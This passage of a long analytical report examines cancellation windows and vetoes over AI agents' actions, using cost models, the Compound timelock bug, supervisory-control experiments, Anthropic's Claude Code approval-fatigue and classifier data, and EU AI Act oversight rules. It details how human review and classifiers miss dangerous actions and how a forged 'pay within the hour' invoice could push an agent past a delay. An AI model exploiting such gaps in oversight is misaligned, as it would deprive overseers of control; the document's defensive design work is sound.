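Consider an action with a one-in-1,000 chance of losing the whole $10 million treasury. Without a window, the expected loss is $10,000. People notice harmful actions at a rate of 0.25 per hour, or after four hours on average, and each hour of delay costs $50. The best window is

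$$W^*=\frac{\ln(0.25\times 10{,}000/50)}{0.25}=\frac{\ln 50}{0.25}\approx 15.6\text{ hours}.$$

The expected cost falls to about $980, of which $780 is the cost of waiting and $200 is the remaining risk that nobody notices.

A window isn't worth having if its first hour costs more than it saves. A $10,000 payment with the same odds has an expected loss of $10, so delaying it for an hour at a cost of $50 isn't worthwhile. If the delay cost $1 an hour, the best window would be 3.7 hours. Each action on the agent's menu therefore needs its own window.

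In the model, people cancel as soon as they notice a problem, and somebody is always watching. If deciding and cancelling take an hour, the window should be an hour longer. If the agent announces an action at 02:00 and everyone is asleep until 07:00, nobody can catch a problem during those five hours, so the best window grows by five hours. An action announced at 18:00 on Friday might wait 63 hours before anyone looks at it, which makes the best window nearly 79 hours and the expected cost about $4,130. On these figures, having somebody watch over the weekend would be worth up to $3,150 per action.

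The company probably doesn't know how quickly its staff notice problems. If the true rate were 0.1 per hour, the 15.6-hour window would have an expected cost of about $2,870, while a 30-hour window would reduce it to $2,000. The company could measure the rate by occasionally inserting a fake payment, which the executor would never send, and timing the cancellation.

The harm from a delay also rarely grows at a constant rate. If an invoice is due in 30 days, waiting 16 hours does no harm, provided the agent announces the payment soon after the invoice arrives. The same goes for payroll, whose date everyone knows weeks ahead. Announcing actions earlier is often the easiest way to allow a long window, although the executor must check before paying that nobody has already paid the invoice by hand.

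### Harms that reviewers never recognise

Some harmful actions look fine however long people study them. A forged invoice might match a real order, with only the bank details changed. Let $q$ be the share of harmful actions that reviewers never recognise. The expected cost becomes

$$C(W)=pL\left[q+(1-q)e^{-\lambda W}\right]+cW,$$

and the best window is

$$W^*=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\!\left(\frac{\lambda(1-q)pL}{c}\right).$$

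If reviewers never recognise 30% of harmful actions, the best window for the $10 million example falls slightly, to 14.2 hours, because delay prevents fewer losses. The expected cost rises to about $3,900, of which $3,000 comes from harms that no window would stop.

| Change to the design | Window | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 hours | $3,910 |
| Double the window | 28.4 hours | $4,430 |
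| Staff notice twice as fast, with the best window for that speed | 8.5 hours | $3,520 |
| Reviewers miss 20% of harms instead of 30%, with the best window for that share | 14.8 hours | $2,940 |

Doubling the window makes things worse, while a modest improvement in recognition saves almost $1,000 per action. The company would do better to show the treasurer that the supplier's bank details changed last week than to extend the window by another night.

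This conclusion assumes that having more time doesn't help people recognize a fraud. But some frauds become obvious only when new information arrives, such as a call from the real supplier asking why the company has changed its bank details, and a longer window would catch some of those. If the call takes three weeks to come, though, few companies could wait that long on every payment, and a quick automatic message to the supplier's old address would probably help more.

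### Three hundred pending actions

Little's law, a standard result about queues, says that the average number of items waiting equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one waits. If the agent announces 20 actions an hour and each waits 15.6 hours, the number pending is

$$N=20\times 15.6\approx 310.$$

Those 20 actions can't all carry the risk in the earlier example, because the agent would then attempt an action that would lose $10 million about once every 50 hours, and the company should switch it off. But the queue is the same length whatever the payments are worth. If each payment were $9,000, about $2.8 million would be pending, and the executor would have to reserve that money so that it wasn't spent on later payments.

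Lengthening the window doesn't give reviewers more time for each action. An agent that announces 20 actions an hour announces 480 a day. One person working an eight-hour day has a minute for each, whether the window lasts a day or a week, and a longer window only lengthens the queue. To give each action more time, the company can hire more reviewers or send fewer actions through the window. If it delayed only one action in 20, the same reviewer would have 20 minutes for each.

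### How long real systems wait

Amazon's cloud service makes customers wait 7 to 30 days before it deletes an encryption key, with 30 days as the default. Deleting a key makes everything encrypted with it permanently unreadable, while keeping it a little longer does almost no harm, so the model would also give a long wait.

Amazon disables the key as soon as the wait begins, so any program that still needs the key fails and somebody is likely to investigate. The customer can then cancel the deletion and switch the key back on. A program that uses the key once a month has roughly a one-in-four chance of failing during a seven-day wait, but will almost certainly fail during a 30-day wait. However, an agent could take a service offline just by scheduling a deletion, so the company might want a short window before the scheduling step too.

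British banks delay only payments that look suspicious. A bank must normally credit the payee by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. Since 30 October 2024, banks have had more time if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a third party's fraud or dishonesty led to the payment. The bank must form its suspicion by the end of the first day after the order, and can then wait up to three more days, according to FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) puts the total at up to four business days.

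The government wanted to give banks time to talk to victims. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* quotes the minister responsible as saying this could "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent". But a bank can't hold every payment for four days. Grant Thornton's *Final guidance on delayed payments to prevent APP fraud* says that suspicion needs an objective factual basis, and that a bank must make the payment as soon as its enquiries show that it should.

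The bank is also liable to the payer for the delay. The *Draft SI The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024) applied that liability whether or not the payment eventually went ahead. The same principle seems good for agents, because a security team that bears none of the consequences of a delay will tend to choose windows that are too long.

Screening payments first can greatly change how long the window should be. If an ordinary $400,000 payment has a one-in-10,000 chance of being fraudulent, a delay that costs $50 an hour isn't worthwhile. If a check flags the payment and the chance rises to one in ten, the best window is about 21 hours. Frauds that the check misses go straight through, so screening increases the share of harms that nobody recognises in time.

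Compound, the lending service on Ethereum, delays changes to its code for at least two days. OpenZeppelin (2019), which audited that code, described this as a move from instant, forced upgrades to delayed ones that users could opt out of. Cuesta Cañada likewise says the traditional purpose of a timelock is to give users time to withdraw their assets. Users who can leave don't need the power to cancel, so the right delay depends on how fast they can learn of a change and withdraw.

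### When Compound's repair had to wait

Compound rewards its users with a token called COMP. On 29 September 2021, a change called Proposal 62 took effect, allowing Compound to set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers. A bug in the new code let some users claim far more COMP than Compound intended.

Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said in The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) that no administrative controls existed to stop the distribution of rewards and that any change had to go through a seven-day process. That process consisted of two days of review, three of voting and two of timelock, according to BeInCrypto's *Compound Finance passes proposal to fix COMP distribution bug*. Compound had adopted it to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through and to take the founding company out of the main decisions, according to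 Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*.

Within hours, a community member known as Arr00 submitted a proposal to disable the rewards, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). Voters approved it by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221. But the change would have made reward claims fail and broken other companies' software that relied on them, so Arr00 cancelled it on 6 October. A better repair, Proposal 64, took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug appeared.

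By the middle of the month, users had returned 163,000 wrongly claimed COMP. Another 130,000 had stayed in the contract, and about 200,000 were still missing. At Blockworks' price of around $300 each, the missing tokens were worth about $60 million.

The timelock made up only two of the seven days. The larger failure was that a week of public scrutiny hadn't exposed the bug in Proposal 62, which had gone through the same process and passed by 729,781 votes to none. The process did give Arr00 time to withdraw a repair that would have caused new problems, so some of the delay was useful even during the emergency.

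The model gives a rough idea of how long the repair should have waited. Losing $60 million over nine days works out at about $280,000 an hour, although users probably didn't claim the tokens at a steady rate. Compound held $18.5 billion of its users' assets at the time. If a rushed repair had a one-in-1,000 chance of letting somebody steal all of them, and people noticed such problems at the same rate as in the treasury example, the best window would have been about 11 hours. On those figures, seven days was far too long, but installing new code immediately would have been reckless.

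### Stopping quickly and loosening slowly

Compound had no way to stop the rewards immediately while leaving everything else to the slow process. A power that could only pause rewards would have put none of the $18.5 billion at risk. Somebody could have used it within minutes, and the repair could then have taken a week without further token losses.

Optimism's plan follows this approach by bypassing an overwhelmed timelock to pause the system. Cuesta Cañada expects a crisis team to resolve the problem before normal operations resume. A thief who gains control of a bypass that can only pause the system can cause an outage. If the bypass can also move money or install code, the thief can do so without waiting for the timelock.

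The same division suits the treasury agent. Cancelling a payment, suspending the agent, lowering a limit and removing a supplier can take effect immediately, while raising a limit, adding a supplier and shortening a window should wait.

Some changes are hard to classify as either cautious or risky. Lengthening a window looks cautious, but somebody could freeze the treasury by setting it to ten years. Removing a person's access is normally a restriction, but that person may be the only one awake who can cancel an action. Arr00's proposal was only a pause, but it would have broken other companies' software. A company should therefore test its pause before it needs one, to find out what else stops working.

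A suspension also has to last until the repair takes effect. If one person can suspend the agent for 24 hours but a change to its menu takes three days, the agent will be running again two days before the change takes effect. A second person has to extend the suspension, and the company needs to know in advance who that is.

Compound forum member kevt suggested a rollback that the community could trigger after a flawed change. This goes further than a pause because it installs code, but that code has already run safely. A rollback might have stopped Compound's excess rewards without waiting for a new fix. It couldn't have recovered tokens that users had already claimed, and returning to old code can be dangerous if the newer version fixed a security hole.

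Emergency spending is harder to speed up safely. On the Friday evening when the treasury's bank may be failing, a pause would trap the money there. The company could prepare by opening an account at a second bank and adding it to the menu months earlier, with a long window for that change. The treasurer could then move the $6 million immediately, because the emergency route could send money only to the company's own account. The second account serves the same purpose as a vault's recovery wallet and carries the same risk, since a thief who controls it gains from every false alarm.

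If the money has to go somewhere new, the company can require more approvers instead of a longer delay. Four people who each check and approve the transfer might give as much protection as a day's delay in a queue that nobody reads. If they can't be reached, the transfer doesn't go out, which is the safe outcome, but the rule doesn't help with a payment that must go out that night.

The agent must not be able to decide that an action is urgent. Otherwise an attacker could get it to skip the window by sending a forged invoice marked "final notice, pay within the hour". Only a person should be able to open the emergency route, and whenever someone uses it, the executor should alert everyone who can cancel the action.

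### Tasks that can't bear delay

Some tasks have a deadline shorter than any useful window. If $R$ is the time people need to notice, decide and cancel, and $D$ is the time before the action becomes useless, a suitable window exists only when

$$R<W\le D.$$

A broker might give the company one hour to deposit more collateral before selling the company's investments. If the treasurer needs seven hours to respond overnight, no window can be long enough for the treasurer and short enough to meet the broker's deadline. Paying somebody to respond within 15 minutes would make a 30-minute window possible. Without that person, the company has to let the agent pay immediately or accept that the broker may sell.

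Immediate payment can still have limits. The agent could send collateral only to that broker's account and only up to $500,000 a day. The company would risk losing $500,000 without any chance to cancel, to avoid a forced sale.

Security work often allows even less time. An agent that waits an hour before blocking a stolen login can't stop thieves who empty a wallet within minutes, as they did at Binance in October 2026. But blocking is a restriction, so the agent can do it immediately and a person can reverse it later. Restarting a failed server or moving traffic away from it can usually work the same way. Trading is harder, because a price may last for seconds and a completed trade can't be undone. A limit on the total position protects the company better than a cancellation window on each trade.

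Actions that destroy things or add permissions are much less often urgent. Deleting a database, closing an account or adding a payee can nearly always wait a day. Exceptions include removing a customer's private data that somebody published by mistake. Even then, the agent can take the data offline immediately and wait to delete it permanently until a person has had time to check the deletion.

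## Whether people use a time-limited veto well

A long enough cancellation window can still fail if the person who could cancel never looks at the pending action or sees nothing wrong with it. Engineers were studying this problem decades before AI agents had access to bank accounts, mostly with pilots and supervisors of unmanned aircraft.

### Asking first and acting unless stopped

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten-level scale of automation, which is still in use, runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer ignores the human. An approval rule is level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human agrees. A veto rule is level 6, where the computer acts unless the human stops it in time.

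How much time the human has to veto an action depends on the version of the scale. In one common wording of level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles) gives the human only "a restricted time to veto".

At level 7 the computer acts and then tells the human. A veto rule can end up working like level 7 without anyone changing a setting. If the treasurer is on a flight until noon, the executor still pays the $400,000 at 08:00, and the treasurer reads the announcement only after the payment.

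Aviation researchers call an approval rule "management by consent." Under "management by exception," the automation can start acting on its own, and the person intervenes if something looks wrong. A cancellation window is management by exception with an announcement and a delay.

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they preferred consent to exception. Most gave control as their main reason, and 78% said that automation had surprised them at some point. Their preference shifted towards exception when a task was less critical, which seems sensible. It also shifted that way when they had a heavy workload or little time, which is when people are most likely to miss a mistake.

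### Thirty seconds to veto a strike

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, consent and exception in 2002, with people supervising up to four simulated aircraft. According to Cummings and Mitchell, consent produced the best performance and situation awareness, but a later study by the same group found no difference.

Cummings and Mitchell tested a veto with a time limit. Twelve people, mainly students and military personnel, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. The researchers divided them into four groups of three:

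- One group worked from a table of text and fired every weapon themselves.
- Another also fired the weapons but had a coloured timeline of the mission.
- A third had the timeline, predictions of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them.
- In the veto group, the computer armed and fired the weapons. A box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action, and the participant could use it to stop the action.

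During the mission, commanders sometimes removed a target from the list, and the participant had to make sure no aircraft fired on it. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the fullest account of what happened. Across all four groups, participants destroyed one removed target in the quieter sessions and seven in the busier ones. Each person had nominally two chances to make this mistake in the quieter session and three in the busier one, so the error rate rose from about 4% to 19%.

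Cummings and Mitchell saw more of these errors in the veto group than in the two groups that had a timeline and fired their own weapons. They suspected automation bias, in which people don't look for evidence that a computer's recommendation is wrong. They concluded that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, although it could suit reconnaissance.

The data don't really support that explanation. With only three people in each group, the difference between the groups was far from statistically significant. The group working from a text table also made more errors than the timeline groups, and deference can't explain those errors because no computer fired for that group. The experiment is better evidence that busy people let bad actions through than that a veto makes people worse at stopping them.

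The errors also had little to do with the 30-second limit. Commanders announced each removed target in a chat window, in red and with a sound, but the participant had to connect that message with a veto box elsewhere on the screen. A treasurer with six hours to veto a payment could make the same mistake, letting it through on Tuesday without connecting it to a colleague's email on Monday that the order had fallen through.

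The veto group understood the current state of the mission best, and their aircraft spent the least time waiting for attention. In the busier session they scored higher than the group with predictions, though not significantly higher than the other two groups. But they were about as slow to answer routine questions as the people who did everything by hand, and they didn't rate their workload as lower. Mitchell and colleagues think the veto group had to work harder to keep track of actions they weren't carrying out themselves. A veto rule may therefore save the treasurer some clicks but still require nearly as much attention.

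Aircraft waited mostly because the participant had lost awareness of the situation and not noticed a problem. This accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Aircraft also waited while the participant was busy with another one or still entering a command. Cummings and Mitchell later estimated in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) that this loss of awareness cut the number of aircraft one person could handle by 36%, even under management by exception.

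More information didn't always help. The group with predictions and suggestions performed worst when busy, because its members kept trying to rearrange events far in the future and neglected what was about to happen. Among overloaded participants, one who concentrated on two aircraft at a time did better than one who tried to watch all four. Similarly, a reviewer with 300 pending payments might do better to check ten properly, as long as the agent doesn't choose which ten.

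People don't always defer to automation. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes US Air Force experiments in which participants took longer to plan routes when the computer did more of the work, because they spent time checking its imperfect suggestions. A company would want its treasurer to check an AI agent's actions in the same way, but checking uses up the time that the veto rule was supposed to save.

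Level 6 has also failed in war. Mitchell and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose crews often ran it in modes close to that level. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

### Pilots who approved the wrong thing

People can agree to things they haven't understood, so an approval rule may not solve the problem, even though nothing happens until a person agrees.

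Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict that the pilots should have caught before letting the automation proceed. Either the instruction contained incompatible goals, or the instruction was fine but the automation would carry it out in the wrong way.

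The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially when they had little time, and so failed to stop the automation. They were particularly bad at noticing when the automation would carry out a reasonable instruction wrongly.

Payments can go wrong in the same two ways. If the agent proposes to pay for equipment that nobody ordered, the treasurer may notice that the purpose is wrong. If the company did order the equipment but the agent misread $40,000 as $400,000, the treasurer sees a familiar order and may not check the amount. Asking for approval gives the treasurer a reason to look at the payment but doesn't show which detail to check.

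### How people supervise a coding agent

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. For a long time it used an approval rule, asking for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

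Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of commands. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they were at least reading the plans, though they may have rejected many because they wanted different software rather than because they saw a danger.

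Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a whole class of commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off. If a company's cancellation window annoys its staff as much, someone will probably ask for a shorter one.

To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and approving the prompt did no harm. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command.

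Fatigue explains part of this. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But reducing the number of prompts wouldn't have been enough, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", which checks each action and blocks those that look risky. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals imply the following split.

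| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% overall. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

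Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works poorly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and a treasurer responsible for $10 million would presumably take more care. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The study is good evidence that people give routine prompts little scrutiny, but weak evidence about how well a treasurer would check a single large payment.

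It also tested approval rather than a veto. Inattentive reviewers have to click to approve an action, and may read something while doing so, whereas an action subject to a veto proceeds if they do nothing. A veto might therefore perform even worse with inattentive reviewers, although people who don't have to click through hundreds of safe actions might have more energy for the suspicious ones.

Experienced users seem to choose something close to management by exception. According to Blockchain News's report on another Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists greater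 trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as possible reasons for the agent's growing independence.

Experienced users' higher rate of interruption doesn't show that they are better supervisors. Once a user has turned off the approval prompts, interrupting is the main way left to object. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted harmful actions or changed their minds about the task. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the source of these figures, cautions that some of the change may reflect people adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. People who dislike working with an agent are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced users are partly self-selected.

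Some tests of safeguards for agents involve no human judgement. The safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Those rates describe only the classifier. Similarly, if an evaluation replaces the human reviewer with a program that always gives the right answer, it measures whether the gate sends the right actions for review and applies the decisions, but not whether a person would notice the danger.

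### The case for a veto, tested on the 02:00 payment

The argument that a veto preserves oversight is roughly that a person remains in control if they could have stopped any action that went ahead. It assumes that the agent can't complete a consequential action without telling the person, and that the person understands the action, judges it independently and has time to cancel it.

All four conditions have to hold for the same payment. The chance of stopping a bad payment is therefore

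$$P(\text{stop})=P(T)\,P(U\mid T)\,P(J\mid T,U)\,P(A\mid T,U,J),$$

where $T$ means that the person is told, $U$ that they understand the action, $J$ that they judge it to be wrong and $A$ that they cancel in time. If each has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the person stops only 66% of bad payments. If people recognise just 13.6% of bad payments, as in Anthropic's test, perfect alerts and a generous window can't raise the total above 13.6%.

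Sending an alert doesn't count as telling someone about a payment unless the company checks that somebody has read it. Suppose the executor sends an alert at 02:00 to the treasurer's phone, which is on silent. The company's records show that it announced the payment, but nobody knows about it until 07:00. If the treasurer is ill that day, nobody finds out before the money leaves at 08:00.

**Understanding.** At 07:00 the treasurer sees the supplier's name, the account number and the amount. The company has never paid this supplier, so the treasurer can't check the account number against an earlier payment, and it could look correct and still be wrong. To spot a misread amount, the treasurer needs the original invoice and the purchase order on the same screen. Otherwise the treasurer has to find them in other systems, much as the participants in the aircraft experiment had to remember messages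 from a chat window.

The announcement probably includes the agent's explanation, such as "invoice matches approved order, supplier verified". If the treasurer accepts this without checking it, a forger who fooled the agent has fooled the treasurer too. To judge the payment independently, the treasurer needs evidence that didn't come through the agent, such as a call to the supplier on a number that wasn't taken from the invoice.

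**Acting in time.** The treasurer has an hour left, which is too little to reach the supplier, and cancelling on suspicion would make a genuine payment seven hours late. At $50 an hour, that delay costs $350, so cancelling makes sense whenever the chance of losing the $400,000 is higher than

$$\frac{350}{400{,}000}\approx 0.09\%,$$

or about one in 1,140. Almost any real doubt is enough. But the treasurer may not see it that way, because a late payment brings an angry phone call and most payments that look slightly odd turn out to be fine. The company should make it clear that nobody will get into trouble for cancelling a good payment. If the treasurer ends up cancelling every large payment until someone has called the supplier, the company is in effect using an approval rule and might as well adopt one.

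A veto therefore lets the treasurer stop the 02:00 payment, but whether they exercise any judgement depends on whether they are awake, what the screen shows and where the evidence comes from. An approval rule has some of the same weaknesses, because the treasurer can misunderstand a payment or defer to the agent under either rule.

### Giving reviewers a better chance

A company can reduce fatigue by showing people fewer actions. It could let small payments to regular suppliers go through within fixed limits, put larger ones through a cancellation window and require approval for the largest. These risk tiers would help, but Anthropic's fresh testers still missed most dangerous commands, so the company also has to use the time it saves for better checks.

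Tiers also create a new way to make mistakes, because people can misjudge which tier an action is in. Ruff and Calhoun found that people did better when two linked tasks had similar levels of automation than when only one was highly automated. They attribute this to people acting on a false belief about what the automation was set to do. A treasurer who has spent the morning on payments that need approval might ignore a suspicious one at 17:00, assuming that it also needs approval, when it will go out at 20:00 unless somebody cancels it. Two tiers are therefore probably better than five, and every pending action should show in plain words what will happen if nobody responds.

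Shifts can help with tiredness. *Human Systems Integration and Automation Issues in SUAVs*, a 2004 Naval Postgraduate School report on small unmanned aircraft, cites a finding that people who have gone 24 hours without sleep detect signals about as well as someone with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, the legal limit for driving in most US states. Waking the treasurer at 02:00 is less extreme than keeping them up for 24 hours, but a colleague in another time zone would still be a better choice. Since Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, a company might also rotate its reviewers after a few dozen items.

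When no colleague is available, the executor can check that somebody is present before treating silence as permission. The payment would wait until an authorised person opened the announcement, and only then would the cancellation window start. If the treasurer opened the announcement at 07:00, a six-hour window would begin, and she could call the supplier at 09:00 with four hours to spare. This keeps the main advantage of a veto rule but delays a genuine payment until 13:00. It would also fail if the treasurer opened 50 announcements at once without reading them.

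A second reviewer helps less than it might seem to. If each of two people catches 13.6% of bad actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch

$$1-(1-0.136)^2\approx 25\%.$$

Reaching 90% would take 16 such people. In practice their mistakes will overlap, as the testers' mistakes overlapped with the classifier's, because a good forgery fools most people. Each may also assume that someone else has checked. The company would gain more by having one person check with whoever placed the order and another check the bank account with the supplier. Anthropic's results also suggest screening cases with a classifier before humans see them, although the humans would then be left with the cases that are hardest for the classifier.

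A company can use test alarms to check whether these measures work. The executor occasionally announces a fake payment that it will never send, and the company records whether anyone cancels it. Anthropic measured its testers similarly. Tests also give reviewers something to find. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and a reviewer sees 480 a day, the reviewer sees a real fraud about once every three weeks, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

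A company needs a fair number of tests to estimate how often reviewers catch fraud. If they catch 40 fake payments out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. Running 50 tests at one a week would take almost a year. The tests also measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of fraud that somebody thought to imitate. Reviewers may guess that an odd payment is a test, but that does no harm as long as they still cancel it.

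For the gravest actions, an approval rule is the better choice because the action doesn't go ahead if the reviewer is asleep, the alert gets lost or everyone is on holiday. The experiments give little reason to think that people judge actions better when asked to approve them, and Olson and Sarter's pilots missed conflicts even though nothing could proceed without their consent. Deleting the only backup or sending most of the treasury to a new account should wait for a person, however long that takes. A veto rule makes more sense where waiting does more harm than an occasional mistake and the mistake is small enough to survive.

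### Article 14 and the unused veto

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it operates. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems,
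- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output,
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The Act originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or running safety components of the electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that controls part of a power grid could be.

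A veto over single actions meets only some of Article 14's requirements. It lets a person override an output, but cancelling one action doesn't halt the system, so Article 14 would require an emergency stop as well. The requirement on automation bias is fairly weak, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still approve a forged invoice.

The Article doesn't require anyone to use the veto a certain number of times. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, there is a 37% chance that a run of 10,000 actions contains none, so a reviewer who cancelled nothing may have done the job perfectly. A reviewer who never opened the alerts would leave the same record. To argue that its oversight was effective, a company would need other evidence, such as when people read the announcements and how many test alarms they caught.

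Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company would have trouble showing that it had done this if it gave the veto to one employee who was asleep for five hours of a six-hour window.

In one case the Act goes further and requires an approval rule. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so an unused veto would not be enough. Some police, migration and border uses are exempt.

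## Delaying the actions of AI agents in practice

A treasurer who spots a bad payment in time to cancel it still depends on software to hold the payment until then and discard it once it is cancelled. The software also has to select which actions to delay, and detect when a payment that was right at 02:00 has become wrong by 08:00.

### One payment from proposal to execution

An agent acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime in which the model only proposes a call and the host application decides whether to run it. The pseudocode below puts a cancellation window of length `W` between the proposal and the decision. A run is one session of the agent's work, and `G` is a grace period after which an unexecuted action expires.

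```
when the agent proposes a call:
    action = fix_arguments(call)
    id     = (run, key(action))
    rule   = classify(action)

    if rule is REFUSE:   refuse
    if rule is RUN_NOW:  release(id, action)
    if rule is APPROVE:  hold until a person decides
    if rule is DELAY:
        queue(id, action, due = now + W, expires = now + W + G)
        notify(cancellers, action)

when a delayed action falls due:
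    lock the queue
    if cancelled(id) or stopped(run):        discard
    else if now > expires:                   discard
    else if not preconditions_hold(action):  discard
    else:                                    release(id, action)

release(id, action):
    if id is in released: refuse as a duplicate
    add id to released, then execute(action)
```

The executor has to work out for itself what a call will do, because the model's request may not show this. For example, a browser agent might ask only to click a button marked "Continue". *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a design in which the executor reads the web page to find out what the click would submit, then shows that to the user. The executor asks for confirmation only when the click would commit the user to something, so that people don't tire of the prompts.

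The executor also builds the key, for example from the supplier and invoice numbers. A retry of the same payment then gets the same key, so the executor can recognise it. If the agent could invent a new key each time, every retry would look like a new payment.

A cancellation stops the payment only if it arrives before the executor locks the queue at 08:00. The executor then checks the payment again. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control layer for agents, does something similar with approvals: a person's approval triggers a new evaluation under the current policy and state instead of executing the action. *Right to History* also sends an approved action back through its checks, because the agent may have lost its permissions in the meantime. The recheck matters even more under a veto rule, because it's possible that nobody has looked at the payment since the agent proposed it.

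The last two steps ensure that the executor pays at most once, but they don't guarantee that it pays. If the executor crashes after recording the release but before contacting the bank, it will refuse a retry and the supplier will go unpaid. If it instead recorded the release after paying, a crash between the two steps could make it pay twice. An unpaid invoice usually costs less than a double payment, and before sending the payment again, someone can ask the bank whether it arrived.

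### Which calls to delay

Delaying every call would make the agent too slow to be useful, because most calls only read data. A delay is most valuable for actions that are easy to cancel before they run but hard to undo afterwards.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five reversibility classes and applies these to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software.

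| Class | What somebody can undo afterwards | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to undo | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Everything, exactly | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | Enough to reach an acceptable state at a known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Perhaps everything, but only with a person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
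| R4, irreversible | Nothing that would recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

An action belongs in R1 only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The class can depend on a call's arguments, since the same database tool may read a record or erase it. Unrecognised calls go into R4.

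The suggested rules don't include a cancellation window. A company could use one in place of "ask" for R2 and for many R3 actions, where it can survive an occasional mistake, and keep requiring approval for R4. It would also have to consider the amount, because a $9 payment and a $9 million payment may be equally hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi warn that reversibility is no substitute for judging severity.

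The labels are uncertain. An AI system helped to draft them, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft. Another 67 put the tool in a less reversible class and six in a more reversible one, so the draft may overstate how reversible the tools are. But Sufi co-wrote the paper and made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, so the match rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the labels or how often independent reviewers would agree.

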